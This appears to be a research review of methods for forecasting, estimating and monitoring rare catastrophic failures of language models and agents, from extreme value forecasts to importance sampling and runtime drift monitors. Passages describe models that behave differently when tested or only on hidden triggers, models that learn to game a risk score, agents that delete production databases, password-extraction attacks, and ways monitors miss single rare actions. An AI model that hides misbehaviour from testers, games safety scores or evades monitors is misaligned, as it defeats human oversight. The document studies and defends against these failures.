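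Schwarzer and Niekum also measured the error on real prompts, using the English prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They based the risk score on the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. They tested six Qwen3 models and five Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, without any extra training. For every model, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the median underestimate ranged from a factor of 5 for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model to a factor of 246 for the 27-billion-parameter one. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

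These figures are weaker evidence against the forecasts than they appear, because each forecast used only 44 prompts, fewer than half the smallest evaluation set in Jones and colleagues' tests, and because picking each model's worst deployment size makes the errors look larger. In a separate analysis with Qwen3-0.6B and a similar score, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 evaluation prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that some scores have an upper limit and that the forecast line continues past it. The error can therefore change direction with the number of evaluation prompts, so no fixed safety margin would correct it.

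### Training a model so that its tail can be forecast

If a model's scores on common inputs reveal little about its scores on rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only common inputs can work well. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model to make its highest scores easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set. They fit the line to the scores in the evaluation set, measure how far it misses the highest scores in the deployment set, and adjust the model's parameters to reduce the squared error.

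Training can make failures more predictable by making them more common. In a version that had no safeguard and kept the split fixed, the forecasts' squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The safeguard lets an input's risk score influence the training only when the resulting change would lower that score. Risk can still increase, because all inputs share the same parameters and lowering one input's score can raise another's.

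The first test was a password game in which Qwen3-0.6B's system prompt contained a secret password and an instruction never to reveal it, and each user prompt tried to extract the password. The rare inputs were attacks that an optimiser had tuned against the model. In the second test, an agent had up to ten steps to reach a goal on an 8 × 8 grid while avoiding traps. Only 0.15% of the layouts had traps, so an evaluation set of 96 layouts usually had no traps at all. Both tests were designed to make the original forecast too low. The table shows how many times smaller the squared error became on passwords and layouts not used in training.

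| Method | Password game | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Training for an accurate forecast | 60 | 14 |
| The same, plus a correction to the forecast | 75 | 52 |
| Ordinary training for the task or for safety | under 6 | 15 |
| The same, plus a correction to the forecast | under 6 | 26 |
| Correction to the forecast only | under 6 | 6 |

A 60-fold reduction in squared error makes the error itself about eight times smaller, and a 14-fold reduction makes it about four times smaller. In the gridworld, ordinary training for higher rewards did as well until the researchers corrected both forecasts using the training layouts.

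In the password experiment, training lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, so it makes no practical difference whether a forecast is off by a factor of two or a thousand. A gentler version of the training, which penalises scores that rise above their original values and limits changes in the spread of the tail, leaves risks large enough for the forecast's accuracy to matter. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in a harder password game and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts. The forecast improved for 33 of 40 held-out sets of WildChat prompts, but every one of those sets contained at least one prompt that became riskier, in the worst case by a factor of ten.

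In the first attempts on WildChat, forecast errors fell in all 12 runs, but the models stopped working normally. When the researchers gave three of them ordinary prompts, none produced a usable reply, and most replies consisted of asterisks. Schwarzer and Niekum don't count those runs as evidence for their method.

### A large change in the tail with a small KL divergence

The KL penalty missed the collapse because it compared the models on the first token generated, and the damage was in the reply. Qwen3 can reason before it replies, and its first token almost always just opens the reasoning.

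The same problem affects a striking figure from the password game. On ordinary prompts, the trained model diverged from the original by only 0.0064 nats at the first generated token, even though the highest probability of a leak had fallen by 40 orders of magnitude. But the experiment measured the risk at the first token of a reply without reasoning, and there the divergence was 1.35 nats, which isn't small.

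The gentler training is a cleaner example. In the harder password game, it produced a divergence of about 0.025 nats at the start of the reply on ordinary prompts, while the highest probability of a leak fell by a factor of 400 on average. The tail became safer, but a monitor that measured only this divergence could not have detected the change. A rise in risk can be just as hard to detect from ordinary prompts.

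A small KL divergence between evaluation and deployment inputs doesn't limit a forecast's error either. Schwarzer and Niekum prove this by adding a rare group of high-scoring inputs to the deployment set. A limit on how much more common high scores can become does help. If an operator can assume that high scores are at most ten times as common in deployment, they can allow for this by forecasting for ten times as many inputs. In the earlier example, this would raise the forecast for 100,000 queries from 1.7% to 6.5%.

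### Extreme value methods in reinforcement learning

The problem with averages also occurs in reinforcement learning. Researchers often train simulated robots by giving each unsafe step a penalty score and requiring the average total per episode to stay below a limit.

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested five standard methods on three navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25. The worst 10% of episodes cost 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget on average. One method, CPO, had an average cost of 19, within the budget, but its worst 10% averaged 139. Where obstacles were dense, the robots under stricter constraints, including several aimed directly at the tail, stopped making progress towards the goal before the tail became safe. In two running tasks, several methods made the worst episodes safe without losing much reward. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail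 can be controlled when a robot can reliably be both safe and successful in the same episode. They measured expected shortfall over the worst ten of 100 episodes, without extrapolating, so the study concerns common failures.

*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes EVO, a method that uses extreme value theory. EVO collects the episodes whose cost is above average, fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the excess, and requires the average cost plus a high quantile of the excess to stay within a set limit. It also trains more often on extreme experiences. In simulated navigation and movement tasks, EVO's cost soon came within the limit of 25 and stayed there, with rewards comparable to those of Constrained Policy Optimization.

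This is good evidence for leaving a margin that depends on the tail, but weaker evidence that the GPD estimates the tail correctly. The theorem behind the GPD applies to high thresholds, and the average is a low one. Gao and colleagues note that the fit can be poor when extreme costs lie close to ordinary ones. They report good results with about 20 samples per fit. But with 20 excesses and a ξ near zero, the 95% interval for ξ runs from about −0.44 to 0.44, so the tail could either have an upper limit or be heavy. Their learning curves also show average costs, which can hide the worst episodes, as Tetteh and Fleming describe.

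In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) used the POT estimate of expected shortfall to train a neural network. When no threshold passes a test of the GPD's fit, the method uses the plain average of the worst losses instead. They applied it to hedging, in which the network trades to offset possible losses on a financial contract. Compared with networks trained on the plain average, theirs behaved similarly in normal markets and lost less in extreme scenarios, at every sample size tested.

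Their estimate of ξ has a built-in ceiling. If the excesses have mean m and standard deviation s, the formula is

ξ = ½(1 − m²/s²),

which is below 0.5 whatever the data. For excesses with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 20, it gives 0.375. Harm from AI agents could have a heavier tail than that. The Danish fire losses already had an estimated ξ of 0.50, and with a heavier tail the method would tend to underestimate the losses it is meant to prevent.

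### How far the results carry over to agents

None of these studies forecasts rare harmful actions by a language model working with real tools. The gridworld agent took several steps, but its world was small enough that the researchers could calculate its expected performance exactly. When they estimated performance from 16 sampled episodes per task, the squared forecast error fell about 30-fold and the agent improved. With one episode per task, the error still fell 6.5-fold, but the average reward dropped from 0.76 to 0.16.

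Estimating elicitation probabilities by running an agent repeatedly would be expensive, since 500 runs on each of 1,000 tasks is half a million runs. If the agent deletes a database in one run in a million, there is a 61% chance that none of those runs contains a deletion. Every task would then have an estimated probability of zero and a score of minus infinity, making it impossible to fit a line to the scores.

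Reading the model's own probabilities avoids this. If the agent in the running example gave an exact deletion command a probability of 1 in a million before each action, the operator could see that after a handful of actions, without waiting for a deletion. But the operator would have to know the command in advance, and an agent can delete a database in many ways. Most current agents also reason before they act, so the probability of the command depends on what the model has written in its reasoning, and a single reading isn't enough. Elicitation probabilities also don't measure severity, so the operator has to account for it when choosing which behaviours to measure.

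Forecasts can also be less accurate when deployment inputs differ from evaluation inputs. Jones and colleagues drew both sets of queries from the same source and looked at deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the evaluation. An agent that gets a new tool or wider permissions faces situations that its old tasks don't represent. When Schwarzer and Niekum evaluated the password game using only the mildest prompts and deployed it against the others, the squared error of the original forecast rose from 3.1 to 13.8. Training on the same mismatch reduced the error about 59-fold, but this required samples of the harsher prompts, so the result doesn't show what happens when a change is unexpected.

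Deliberate misbehaviour could make the forecast fail completely. Jones and colleagues assumed attackers who don't adapt to the model's answers. A model that misbehaves only when it sees a particular cue, or only when it believes nobody is testing it, could appear harmless on every evaluation input. Random sampling may never include the inputs that trigger the misbehaviour.

Training against a risk score is also risky because a model can learn to lower the score without becoming safer. The password score covered only the first token of the reply, so a model could have learned to reveal the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each of the original and trained versions of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original revealed the password in 388 replies, 170 of them only after the first token, while the trained version revealed it in none.

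## How can testing measure failures too rare to sample?

An agent that takes a million actions without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 3 in a million, by the rule of three (a 95% confidence bound), and most failures of interest may be rarer than that. Testers can instead deliberately make the failure more common, count how often it happens, and correct the estimate for what they changed.

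### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws samples from a second distribution, the proposal, in which the failure is common. If the original agent produces an output y with probability P(y), and the proposal produces it with probability R(y), the sample gets the weight P(y)/R(y). The estimated failure probability from N samples is

(1/N) Σ P(yᵢ)/R(yᵢ),

where the sum covers only the samples that contain the failure. If the proposal makes an output 500,000 times more likely, that output counts as 1/500,000 of a failure. Over many repeated tests the estimates average out to the true probability, provided the proposal gives some probability to every failure the agent could produce.

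Suppose the agent in the running example can delete the database in two ways. It sends a command to the database with probability 2 × 10⁻⁷, and it deletes the whole storage volume with probability 8 × 10⁻⁷, for a total of 10⁻⁶. Testers alter a copy of the agent and sample 1,000 actions from it.

| | Database command | Volume deletion | Typical estimate | Apparent 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
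| Original agent | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 | none |
| Good proposal | 0.1 | 0.4 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.94 to 1.06 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Poor proposal | 0.5 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.88 to 2.12 × 10⁻⁷ |

With the good proposal, about 500 of the 1,000 samples contain a deletion, each with a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁶, so the estimate is 500 × 2 × 10⁻⁶/1,000 = 10⁻⁶. Direct sampling would need about a billion actions for the same precision.

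The poor proposal produces just as many deletions, but in about 1,249 of every 1,250 tests, all of them are database commands. Those tests give an estimate that is a fifth of the true value, with a narrow interval that doesn't reflect the error. The formula is still correct on average because the remaining test contains a volume deletion, which has a weight of 1 and raises the estimate to 0.001, a thousand times too high.

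Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of the estimate, relative to the squared probability, into two parts:

(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

Here r is how often the failure occurs under the proposal, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the original agent's mix of failures and the proposal's mix. The good proposal has the same mix as the agent, so χ² is zero. For the poor proposal, χ² is about 400,000. Its true standard deviation is 28 times the probability being estimated, but the standard deviation calculated from the samples is only 3% of the estimate. Testers can't detect this by checking how even the weights are, because the failures with huge weights are missing from the sample.

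### Harmful replies from models that usually refuse

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies the method to chat models. It begins with direct sampling. The researchers gave five models 313 harmful requests, such as how to write a deceptive email that gets people to reveal their bank details. The requests used no tricks to get around the models' training. The researchers first took one reply per request, always choosing the most probable next token, and then sampled 10,000 replies at random. A judge model decided which replies were harmful.

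| Model | Harmful answer in the single reply | At least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples also changed the ranking. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B until about 1,000 samples per request, and less safe after that.

The judge may have wrongly flagged some of these replies as harmful. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 reply in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" reply for 63% of requests even if a model always refused. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge errs less often, at least on that model's refusals.

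To build a proposal, the researchers compared a model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes text) on safe and unsafe examples. Adding the average difference to the activations makes the model more likely to do harm. They then brought this unsafe version closer to the original by mixing the two models' probabilities and by switching to the original after the first few tokens. Using a tenth of the requests, they searched over these settings and chose the version whose harmful replies best matched the original's.

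The resulting estimates agreed with those from direct sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000, whereas the same number of direct samples would have a 5% chance of including even one harmful reply. But the comparison used only 10,000 direct samples per request, so it can't confirm the method's much lower estimates, such as 5 × 10⁻¹².

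Small changes in wording greatly changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability was about 1 in a million. Another model reworded the question 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards, and the worst rewording raised the probability to 19%. An estimate for one request is therefore a poor guide to similar requests. The forecasts for unseen queries described earlier deal with this by using estimates for many requests. They also avoid a weakness of Jones and colleagues' main test, which measured the probability of one exact sentence instead of any harmful answer.

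### Reaching one in a billion

Testers may not have any unsafe examples of a very rare failure. Yang and colleagues avoid needing them by training the proposal, which starts as a copy of the model. They repeatedly adjust its parameters to raise a substitute score that tends to go with the failure, such as the probability of a delete command. A KL penalty keeps the copy close to the original, and the penalty grows when the importance weights become too uneven.

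It is safer for the substitute score to be too broad than too narrow. Suppose the failure is that an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes data. A score for any delete command would also favour harmless failed attempts, but these only waste samples. A score for one particular delete command would miss the others and could produce the same underestimate as the poor proposal above. In the experiments, a penalty that was too weak let the copy settle on a few easy ways of producing the event, and the estimates were far too low.

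Yang and colleagues tested more than 300 events with probabilities down to 10⁻⁹. Most of these events were the appearance of a particular token in a text of at most 50 tokens generated by GPT-2 Small or Gemma-2. Such simple events let them check their results against a reference value, which they calculated by adding up the probability that the model gave to the token at each position. Every text therefore contributed to the reference value, even if the token never appeared in it.

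For ten events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token texts, the method typically needed about 1,100 samples to come within a factor of ten of the truth 95% of the time, while direct sampling needed about 92 million. Even including the computation used to train the copy, the method reduced total computation by a factor of about 950. The reduction was much smaller for events that could happen in many ways. Among five events that each required three given tokens to appear in any order, the method saved computation only for the rarest, by a factor of 11.

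In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, without a proposal. They periodically pause to shift sampling towards unfinished texts that look more likely, based on the model's activations, to end in the failure. This improved on direct sampling in safety tests with both small and large models. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) call the field "still in its infancy". They bias their sampling towards texts with unusual scores. When Yang and colleagues ran this method on their own events, it recorded no cases of any event rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

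### Subset simulation

If a failure has degrees of severity, testers can approach it in stages. Let F₁, F₂ and so on be increasingly severe events, each contained in the one before, and let Fₘ be the failure itself. Then

P(Fₘ) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(Fₘ | Fₘ₋₁).

Each factor can be large enough to estimate from a modest sample even when the product is tiny. For example, six factors of 0.1 multiply to one in a million.

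Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use this in a system called RARETRAP. One of their measures of severity is the length of a reply, and the failure is a reply of at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes computing resources. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, they began with 1,000 random prompts. The longest 10% of replies had at least 878 tokens. They kept those 100 prompts and made small random changes to them, rejecting any change that brought the reply back under 878 tokens, until they again had 1,000. The top 10% of the new replies had at least 1,719 tokens. The next stage gave a threshold of 8,118 tokens, and in the last one 33.5% of replies reached 20,000. The estimate is therefore

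0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 3.35 × 10⁻⁴.

This took 3,700 prompts. The same number of direct samples would contain about one such reply. The advantage over direct sampling grows as the replies become rarer, since measuring a probability of one in a million would take about 5,500 prompts at the same rate.

Eshra and colleagues used RARETRAP to test ten open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They report that as few as 200 evaluations can be enough, but only when at least 10% of prompts caused the failure and RARETRAP sampled it directly. Rarer failures took 1,900 to 3,700 evaluations. The method's estimates agreed with direct sampling in four comparisons, but nobody has checked it on much rarer failures.

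The study also covered only mild behaviours, overlong and repetitive replies, and it tested the two commercial models only for length. In nearly every GPT-5.4 reply that reached the limit, hidden reasoning used all the tokens, so the user would have received no text.

The probabilities depend on an artificial distribution of prompts. RARETRAP picks a random point in a 200-dimensional space and uses a helper model's vocabulary to turn it into a string of 40 tokens that users might never type. Claude's provider blocked 73% of these prompts with a safety filter. Changing the helper model changed the estimates by up to a factor of about 100. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B wrote overlong replies to 55% of prompts with one helper and 0.9% with another. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the figures as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as failure rates among real users.

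Destroying a database has no obvious equivalent of a slightly longer reply. *SCARCE* (2026) makes the same point about jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and replaces the handmade severity score with one learned from data. The ideal score for an unfinished output would be the probability that it will end in the failure. But Yang and colleagues note that, before any output has been generated, this score is the same probability that testers are trying to find.

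### Estimating risk without finding a failure

All the methods so far have to produce examples of the failure. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes to estimate the probability from the structure of the network instead. Suppose an action counts as catastrophic only if 20 internal features are all active, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, a tester can calculate the probability as 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, without finding an input that activates them all.

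The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, wants estimates of very rare failures mainly to detect AI systems that pretend to be safe during testing. It mainly argues that complex catastrophes rarely happen by accident. An honest engineering assistant is extremely unlikely to stumble on a working plan for a doomsday device. A malicious one has to recognise every test, and if it mistakes even one in a trillion for real use, it will propose such plans far more often than the honest one. If the honest assistant's rate is 10⁻⁴⁰ and the malicious one's is 10⁻¹², an estimate off by a factor of a billion is still accurate enough to tell them apart.

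The argument is much weaker for simple harm. Deleting a database takes one command, and the agent at PocketOS found that command during a routine task. An honest but careless agent could easily cause this kind of harm more often than a malicious agent hiding its intentions.

The proposal also needs a detector that recognises catastrophic actions. If a capable system can take a harmful action that the detector can never recognise, the estimated risk from that action is zero. If the detector wrongly flags harmless actions more often than once in a trillion, its mistakes hide the difference between the two assistants. A malicious system might also wait to act until it sees an input that testers don't know about and can't construct, such as the solution to a puzzle that it expects someone to solve later.

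Estimating the probability is hard too. ARC's simplest approach models the activations one layer at a time, which ARC considers fundamentally flawed. For example, a network might calculate a complicated yes-or-no answer in one layer, calculate it again in the next, and check that the two agree. They always do, but a model that doesn't track how the first answer was calculated treats them as two independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of agreement. Critics also say that tracking all such connections could take more compute than training the network did. ARC accepts that accurate estimates are impossible to compute efficiently in general, and hopes for estimates good enough to reveal deliberate harm.

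In the first experiments, two versions of importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often random input would make a particular token the most likely next one in networks with one, two or four layers. They used about 4.3 billion samples to find the true probabilities, which were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the network.

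The main structural method tested split the final activations from each run into two uncorrelated parts, then combined every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The method beat direct sampling but not importance sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, which is one cause of error.

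Wu and Hilton still see a reason to pursue structural methods. A network might fail only when the cryptographic hash of its input equals a particular value. Because these hashes are designed so that nobody can work backwards from a value to an input, finding a failing input would be practically impossible. But anyone who understood the network could estimate the probability of failure by treating the hash as random.

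The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since moved to simpler networks, according to a summary of a talk by Hilton, *Low probability estimation*. ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets the goal of matching random sampling. Given the same computing time, a method that reasons from an explanation of a network's structure should have an average error no larger than that of sampling. In 2025 ARC reported an algorithm that does this for networks with random weights, though the proof was still in progress. It also reported partial results for two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. In 2026 ARC launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks.

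A method that is only as accurate as sampling would not be enough for rare catastrophes. If the true probability is one in a million, an estimate from 10,000 direct samples has a typical error of about one in 100,000. A method that always estimated zero would have a smaller error, one in a million. ARC expects its methods to do much better than sampling on trained networks, because these contain more structure to exploit, but the results so far don't establish that.

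### The difference from red-teaming

In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately search for inputs that make a system fail. A successful search proves that a failure is possible and gives developers an example to fix, but it doesn't show how often the failure will happen. If a red team finds a request that makes an agent delete a database, users might send something similar every day or never. The share of attacks that succeed doesn't measure that frequency either, because it depends on how good the attackers are.

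Wu and Hilton show that a red-teaming program can serve as the proposal for importance sampling if testers can calculate how much more often it produces each input than ordinary use does. They did this with an existing program for finding jailbreaks. This would be hard with a human red team because nobody knows the probability that a person would write a given prompt. Human red-teamers can still supply the unsafe examples that some proposals need, and they may find a way to cause failures that a proposal has missed.

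### Agents with real tools

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* gives a formula for conversations with several turns but does not test it. The weight is the product of the probability ratios for everything the model writes, including its reasoning. The same approach should work for an agent. If the tools' responses depend only on what the agent has done, they are equally likely under both versions of the model and don't need a ratio.

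Long tasks make the weights unstable. Suppose a proposal also changes the agent's wording slightly in ways unrelated to the failure, by 0.01 nats of Rényi divergence (of order two) per token. Over 50 tokens, 1,000 samples have an effective sample size of about 600, but over 1,000 tokens, a million samples have an effective sample size of only about 45. Testers can limit this instability by altering the agent only at the few points where it chooses a dangerous action, but they have to know where those points are.

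A proposal that deletes a database half the time also has to run in a sandbox, a closed copy of the real environment. The weights correct for the changes to the agent but not for differences between the sandbox and the live system. Testers also need access to the model's probabilities, which many companies that use agents don't have.

A staged method like subset simulation avoids some of these problems, because testers can sample the unaltered agent. Suppose an agent loses access to a system in 1 task in 100, finds a stray access token in 1 of 100 such cases, and uses it to delete the database in 1 of 100 of those. It would then delete the database this way in one task in a million. Testers could run 10,000 tasks, save the state of the roughly 100 that lose access, and continue each of these 100 times with fresh randomness. Doing the same with the roughly 100 runs that find a token would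 produce about 100 deletions from a total of 30,000 full or partial runs. With 30,000 ordinary tasks, testers would have about a 3% chance of seeing any deletions.

Continuing from saved states also preserves hidden conditions that affect several steps. These conditions can make it wrong to multiply the results of separate tests. But runs that start from the same state are not independent, so 100 deletions may provide much less information than 100 independent ones would. Testers would also have to restore the whole sandbox, including its files, permissions and memory, thousands of times.

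The staged estimate seems the most practical of these methods for an agent that uses tools, and importance sampling is a good addition where testers know the dangerous command and have the model's weights. This is a judgement based on how the methods work, because the tests by Yang and colleagues, by Eshra and colleagues and in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* all examined written replies, not actions. The staged estimate covers only deletions that pass through the chosen stages. If the agent more often deletes the database by misreading an ordinary cleanup request, without losing access or finding a token, the 100 recorded deletions will again give a precise estimate that is too low.

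## How should a monitor detect rare catastrophic actions while an agent runs?

No test before release can rule out every rare failure, so operators also monitor agents while they work. Divergence scores help when a broad change in behaviour comes before the harm.

In a finance simulation in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, monitoring the whole distribution of decisions gave an earlier warning than counting prohibited ones. The researchers made the behaviour drift in half of the 200 test runs. For 70 steps, probability moved only among the seven harmless categories. Then the prohibited category began to grow from its normal 1%, and the run counted as a violation once that category passed 10%. Each monitor was allowed to raise false alarms in at most 5% of the normal runs. The distribution monitor, which used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, raised an alarm a median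 of 65 steps before the violation, compared with 12 steps for the counter.

Both monitors eventually distinguished drifting runs from normal ones without error, so they differed only in timing, because the researchers built in 70 steps of harmless change. Without those steps, the counter would probably have been at least as fast, since random variation in the other seven categories doesn't affect it. The simulation also defines harm as a rate. Normal agents made about four prohibited decisions among the 400 in each step, and a violation meant about 40, so a single deleted database would have added only one to the count.

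### Drift monitors and their tests

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) combines 12 measures into an Agent Stability Index between 0 and 1, including how often agents choose each tool, the order in which they use tools, and how often a person has to step in. The index covers windows of 50 interactions and uses the first 20 as its baseline. It signals drift when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

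No single measure counts for more than 10% of the index. If the index starts at 0.94, as it did in Rath's control group, it stays at 0.84 or higher even when one measure falls from 1 to 0. The baseline also covers only the first 20 interactions, so an action that an agent takes in 1% of interactions has an 82% chance of not appearing in it.

Rath tested the index on 847 simulated workflows. Drifting agents completed 51% of their tasks, compared with 87% for stable ones, and needed human help about three times as often. These are averages, and Rath doesn't report how bad the worst single action was.

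Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, describe RiskGate, a system that calculates one KL divergence over the last 300 transaction outcomes and another over the last 200 tool calls. They set each threshold at the score that 0.5% of 5,000 simulated normal windows exceed, so that the two scores together raise a false alarm at most 1% of the time. RiskGate blocks the agent's action if either score exceeds its threshold.

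Marín and Chaudhary haven't yet measured how well RiskGate works, but they compare its design with 11 failures that other researchers recorded during two weeks of experiments with live agents. They rate its coverage as high for two, partial for eight and low for one. Both high ratings are for agents that overload a system, which is a sustained change in behaviour. For the agent that responded with disproportionate force, they rely on fixed rules that block destructive operations, not on the divergence.

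Narayanan and Nagaraj (*Recursive Governance*, 2026) monitor the reasoning that agents write before they act. Software converts each reasoning text into a vector, averages the vectors from the latest 100 runs, and scores how far the direction of this average has turned from that of the approved runs. If the score is above a set threshold but no more than 1.5 times that threshold, a person reviews a sample of the reasoning. If the score is higher, or stays above the threshold too long, the agent is taken offline.

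The threshold must account for how many runs are averaged. Narayanan and Nagaraj require at least 500 approved runs for the riskiest agents. Splitting those runs in half and comparing the halves underestimates the normal variation, because an average over 100 runs varies more than an average over 250. In their simulation, a threshold set this way flagged about 90% of normally behaving agents in the riskiest group. Simulating the comparison with the correct numbers of runs fixed the problem.

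The system was tested on 17 imaginary agents, with random vectors in place of real reasoning. The seven agents whose vectors were shifted scored 3.3 to 8.3 times the threshold, and the other ten stayed below it. But the shift was large, and because the score is an average, a single unusual run barely changes it. Suppose 99 of the last 100 runs match the baseline exactly, and the reasoning in the other run is so different that its vector is perpendicular to the rest. The score is then about 0.00005, roughly 400 times below the threshold of 0.02 for the riskiest agents.

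### Harm without a change in behaviour

A divergence score can't give early warning if the agent behaves as usual until the catastrophic action. This can happen when an agent sends a routine command to the wrong target, as in Grigorev's case.

Sometimes the agent's behaviour doesn't change. Suppose an agent runs the same cleanup command every night in a test environment, and an operator then gives its access token broader permissions. The next cleanup may reach the production database, even though the command log looks the same as before.

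Metrics for a large fleet can also miss a change in one agent. If 1 of 10,000 equally active agents starts behaving completely differently, the fleet's overall distribution of behavior shifts by at most 0.0001 in total variation distance.

A task may still show warning signs before a catastrophic action. The PocketOS agent, for example, searched for an access token before it deleted the database. That search would barely change the average for a large fleet, but software that checked each task separately could have stopped the agent when it tried to use the token. A monitor for catastrophic actions therefore has to examine individual actions and tasks as well as averages.

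### Scoring an action before it runs

To stop an action, the monitor has to check it before it takes effect. An operator can make this possible by routing every command through a gateway, a program between the agent and its tools that can hold back commands.

For each command, the gateway needs an estimate of the probability p that the command is harmful and of the loss L if nobody can undo it. The estimate of L should depend on the command's actual target, the powers of the access token and the state of the backups, because the name of the tool says little about these. If r is the chance of undoing the harm in time and C is the cost of doing so, the expected loss is

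p × [rC + (1 − r)L].

This formula puts severity and reversibility on one scale. Suppose two actions are both irreversible. The first has a 10% chance of losing $10,000, and the second has a 0.1% chance of losing $10 million. The expected losses are $1,000 and $10,000, so a reviewer with time for only one should choose the second, although it is 100 times less likely to cause harm.

Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, published *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* in September 2025. The report, whose authors include people from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities, argues that agents need real-time monitoring because they act directly. It says the amount of monitoring should depend on the stakes, whether the action is reversible, and what the agent's design allows it to do. An agent that schedules meetings needs little monitoring, but one that transfers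 money, deletes records or sends messages needs more, especially if it chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions. Since no single check catches everything, the report recommends checks before an action, during it and across several steps.

The monitor should keep the highest action score as well as the average. If 9,999 actions score 2 out of 100 and one scores 95, the average is 2.01, which nobody would notice, but the maximum is 95. The daily maximum tends to rise with the number of actions, so an operator comparing a busy day with a quiet one has to allow for that.

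A total for each task is also useful, because an agent can do great harm in small steps. Marín and Chaudhary give the example of five transfers of $4,800 to the same account. Each is unremarkable, but together they may be a way to stay below a limit that triggers extra checks. RiskGate has a separate component that looks for such patterns in an agent's plan.

Combining everything into one overall score would bring back the problem with averages. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* recommends keeping access to payments and the right to take irreversible actions as separate conditions that good ratings elsewhere can't offset.

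This monitoring depends on having the right records. Another Partnership on AI report, *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, found that the software frameworks companies use to build agents don't consistently produce them.

### Setting the threshold with SPOT

The operator also has to decide how high a score must be to raise an alarm. One approach is to start from the number of alarms people can review. With 100 million actions a day and time for 1,000 reviews, about 1 action in 100,000 can raise an alarm. The peaks over threshold (POT) method estimates the score that this share of actions exceeds. If the gateway's estimated losses had the same tail as the earlier example with ξ = 0.5, the alarm threshold would be about $71,000.

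This threshold controls only the number of alarms. A catastrophic action with a low score raises no alarm, however well the tail fits, so the operator also needs a fixed rule, such as having a person review every command that could lose more than $10 million.

SPOT, short for streaming peaks over threshold, updates the alarm threshold as new scores arrive. Siffer, Fouque and colleagues designed it to find anomalies in any stream of numbers (*Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, 2017). The user chooses q, the share of normal values that may raise an alarm. SPOT then takes about 1,000 values and sets a lower threshold t that 2% of them exceed. It fits a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) to the amounts by which those 20 or so values exceed t, and uses the fit to calculate the alarm threshold z, which a share q of values should exceed.

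When a new value is above z, SPOT raises an alarm and leaves the value out of later fits so that one disaster doesn't increase z for the next. A value between t and z is a peak, so SPOT adds it to the fit and recalculates z. A value below t only increases the count of observations.

Siffer and colleagues tested SPOT on network traffic to detect attackers who send many connection requests in search of a way in. They calculated the share of data packets that were connection requests in each 50-millisecond window. With q at 1 in 10,000, SPOT detected 86% of the malicious traffic and wrongly flagged less than 4% of the rest. The false-positive rate was much higher than q partly because each alarm flagged all the traffic in its window, including harmless traffic.

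SPOT assumes that the distribution of normal values never changes. A second version, DSPOT, allows for drift by subtracting the average of the last d normal values from each new value and applying SPOT to the difference. After an explosion at a French nuclear power plant in February 2017, DSPOT flagged the fall in the share price of the plant's operator, EDF, at about the time of the official announcement.

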